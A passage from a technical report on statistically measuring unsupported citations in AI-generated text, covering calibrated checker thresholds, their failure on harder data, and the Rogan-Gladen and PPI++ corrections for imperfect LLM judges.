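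The method does not limit the number of false alarms. A checker that gave random scores would still meet a 90% target, but only by flagging about 90% of all citations, supported or not. A good checker meets the same target with far fewer flags. A developer should therefore measure the false alarm rate separately before deciding whether people can review everything the checker flags.

The share of accepted citations that are supported also depends on how many citations were unsupported to begin with, so a 90% catch rate doesn't mean that 90% of the accepted citations are supported. *CiteGuard* uses a related method to limit the share of unsupported claims among those a system accepts. With a limit of 10%, that share fell from 28–31% to below 10%, and the system kept 86% to 92% of the supported claims. This kind of limit suits a system that removes doubtful claims automatically. If the system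 sends them to a reviewer instead, a guaranteed catch rate is more suitable.

### When new citations are harder than the calibration set

The guarantee holds only if new unsupported citations resemble those in the calibration set. Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore-3B on QASA, a set of questions about research papers with human-labelled supporting passages. The unsupported examples paired an answer with another passage from the same paper. On held-out examples of this kind, the catch rates matched the targets of 90%, 94% and 98%.

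The researchers then applied the same thresholds to the 71 unsupported claims from SciFact. These were harder because the passages covered the same subjects as the claims and shared many of their words.

| Target catch rate | Threshold | Catch rate on QASA | Catch rate on SciFact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

Unsupported examples scored an average of 0.20 on QASA and 0.50 on SciFact, so many of the unsupported SciFact claims scored above the thresholds. Catching 90% of the unsupported SciFact claims required a threshold of 0.83. At that threshold, the checker would flag about 46% of the AI systems' citations, compared with 2.5% to 6.1% at the original threshold of 0.42. Goo and colleagues expect real citation errors to be harder to catch than the QASA examples but easier than the SciFact ones.

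Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a system that removes doubtful claims from answers (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*). When they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and tested it on claims from another model, factuality could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The system also missed the target when they planted plausible false claims in the test answers. Adding enough similar claims to the calibration set fixed this, but the system then removed every claim from many more answers.

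A developer should therefore calibrate on citations from the system the checker will monitor. Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 citations that the checker has flagged, but this could set the threshold too low. It leaves out the unsupported citations that the checker passed, which have the highest scores of all the unsupported ones. A random sample avoids this but requires much more labelling. If 5% of citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 4,000 to find 200 unsupported ones.

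### Correcting a reported error rate

A judge's reported error rate includes its false alarms and leaves out the errors it missed. If the developer knows the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate, simple algebra can correct for both. The judge flags some of the wrong claims and some of the correct ones:

reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

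reported rate = false alarm rate + true rate × (catch rate − false alarm rate)

and therefore

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. It works only if the catch rate is higher than the false alarm rate.

The judge from the first section caught 25% of false claims, raised false alarms on 5% of true ones, and flagged 9 of 100 claims. The corrected rate is (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.20, which matches the 20 claims that were false.

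A raw rate can be too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show where the direction changes. In this report's terms, the judge overstates the error rate when the true rate is below

false alarm rate / (false alarm rate + 1 − catch rate)

and understates it when the true rate is higher. For the judge in the example, the dividing line is 0.05 / 0.80, or about 6%. A judge can therefore make a very accurate model look worse than it is and an inaccurate model look better.

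The corrected rate is only as reliable as the measured catch rate and false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Ignoring their small adjustments for limited samples, the standard error is

√[r(1 − r)/N + p²c(1 − c)/U + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/S] / (c − f)

Here *r* is the reported rate, *p* the corrected rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. *N* is the number of claims judged, and *U* and *S* are the numbers of wrong and correct claims in the labelled set.

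The next table compares the judge from the example with a better one. In both cases, the true rate is 20% and the measured false alarm rate is 5%. The intervals assume 1,000 judged claims and a labelled set of 100 wrong and 100 correct claims.

| Catch rate | Reported rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval | Corrected rate if false alarms are really 4% or 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 9% | 20% | 0% to 41% | 24% or 16% |
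| 90% | 22% | 20% | 15% to 25% | 21% or 19% |

The weak judge's interval is too wide to be useful, because dividing by the small difference between its catch rate and false alarm rate magnifies every error. Judging more claims would barely help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled set. In both examples, labelling more correct claims would help more than labelling more wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to decide how to divide the labelling between the two.

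*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a fairly accurate judge, GPT-5.4, which decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the rates were the same across all of them.

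### When the correction gives an impossible answer

The same formula gives impossible results for the checkers that Goo and colleagues tested. The table applies the error rates measured on SciFact to the 300 citations from the literature-review systems. Goo and colleagues did not make this calculation.

| Checker | Share flagged | Catch rate on SciFact | False alarm rate on SciFact | Corrected rate |
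| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttrScore-3B | 4.3% | 53.5% | 10.2% | −14% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 91.6% | 54.0% | −126% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 17.7% | 97.2% | 75.2% | −261% |

The share of unsupported citations can't be negative. If DeBERTa-NLI had flagged 75.2% of the supported citations, as it did on SciFact, it would have flagged at least 75.2% of the sample. It flagged only 17.7%, so its false alarm rate must have been far lower on these citations. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o. Chance could explain the result for AttrScore-3B, because its false alarm rate on the 802 other SciFact pairs was only 5.8%, which gives a corrected rate of about −3%.

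The error rates measured on SciFact therefore do not apply to the 300 citations. This may be because the models wrote their sentences from the cited passages and kept much of the wording, which makes support easier to recognise.

This also weakens one of Goo and colleagues' conclusions. They attribute much of the high unsupported rate under strict checkers to false alarms, because those checkers rejected so many supported claims on SciFact. They may be right, but the SciFact rates don't prove it. Without human labels for the 300 citations, we can't tell how many of DeBERTa-NLI's 53 flags were correct.

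A corrected rate between 0% and 100% can still be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on difficult exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
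| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Adjusted human sample (PPI++) | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison less accurate than using the raw verdicts, and the whole 95% interval favoured the wrong model. Separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

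PPI++ starts with the error rate that people find in a labelled sample of the model's answers, then uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on all answers − flag rate in the sample)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. If people find errors in 10% of the sample, and the judge flags 12% of the sample and 14% of all answers, a λ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 11%.

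Which method to use depends on how the labelled claims were chosen. PPI++ is usually safer when they are a random sample from the answers being evaluated. If a developer has added false claims to the labelled set, its error rate no longer represents the model's, and PPI++ can be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula still works in that case, provided the catch rate and false alarm rate are the same for the added claims and the model's own errors.

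Neither method helps much when the judge catches very few errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that readers can infer almost nothing about the true error rate when such a judge reports a rate near zero.

### What to report with a factuality score

A statement such as "8% of citations were unsupported" means little without details of how the rate was measured. The table lists what a published score should include, with an invented example.

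| Item | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker | Model, version and full prompt | AttrScore-3B with the published prompt |
| Threshold | The cut-off and how the developer chose it | Flag scores of 0.60 or lower, set on 200 unsupported citations from the same system |
| Evidence | What the checker could read | The full text of each cited page |
| Date | When the developer saved the pages and ran the checker | 2 November 2026 |
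| Missing evidence | How undecided claims and unreadable pages counted | 60 pages did not load; excluded and reported separately |
| Uncertainty | Catch rate, false alarm rate, sample sizes and a confidence interval | 8% of 2,000 citations flagged; 6.5% after correction (95% interval 3.9% to 9.1%) |

The example's corrected rate assumes a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 3%, measured on another 200 unsupported and 400 supported citations. A developer should measure these rates on citations that were not used to set the threshold, because otherwise the catch rate could look too high.

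The amount of text the checker reads can matter as much as the choice of model. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the beginning of a passage makes the unsupported rate look several times higher. Their procedure searches the whole passage in overlapping sections and accepts the claim if any section supports it.

An ordinary confidence interval also leaves out how results vary with the prompt's wording, the judge model and its temperature, a setting that controls randomness (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). Adding more test questions narrows the interval but does not reduce this variation. A developer can estimate the variation by repeating part of the test with another judge model and a reworded prompt.

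NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends using the same criteria and graders for every model being compared. Rankings can be more stable than rates. In Goyal and colleagues' audit, finance had the highest share of unsupported claims with both checkers, though one put it at 37.5% and the other at 13.5%. But Fiedler's biology results show that a shared judge can still favour the wrong model, so the human-labelled sample should include answers from every model.
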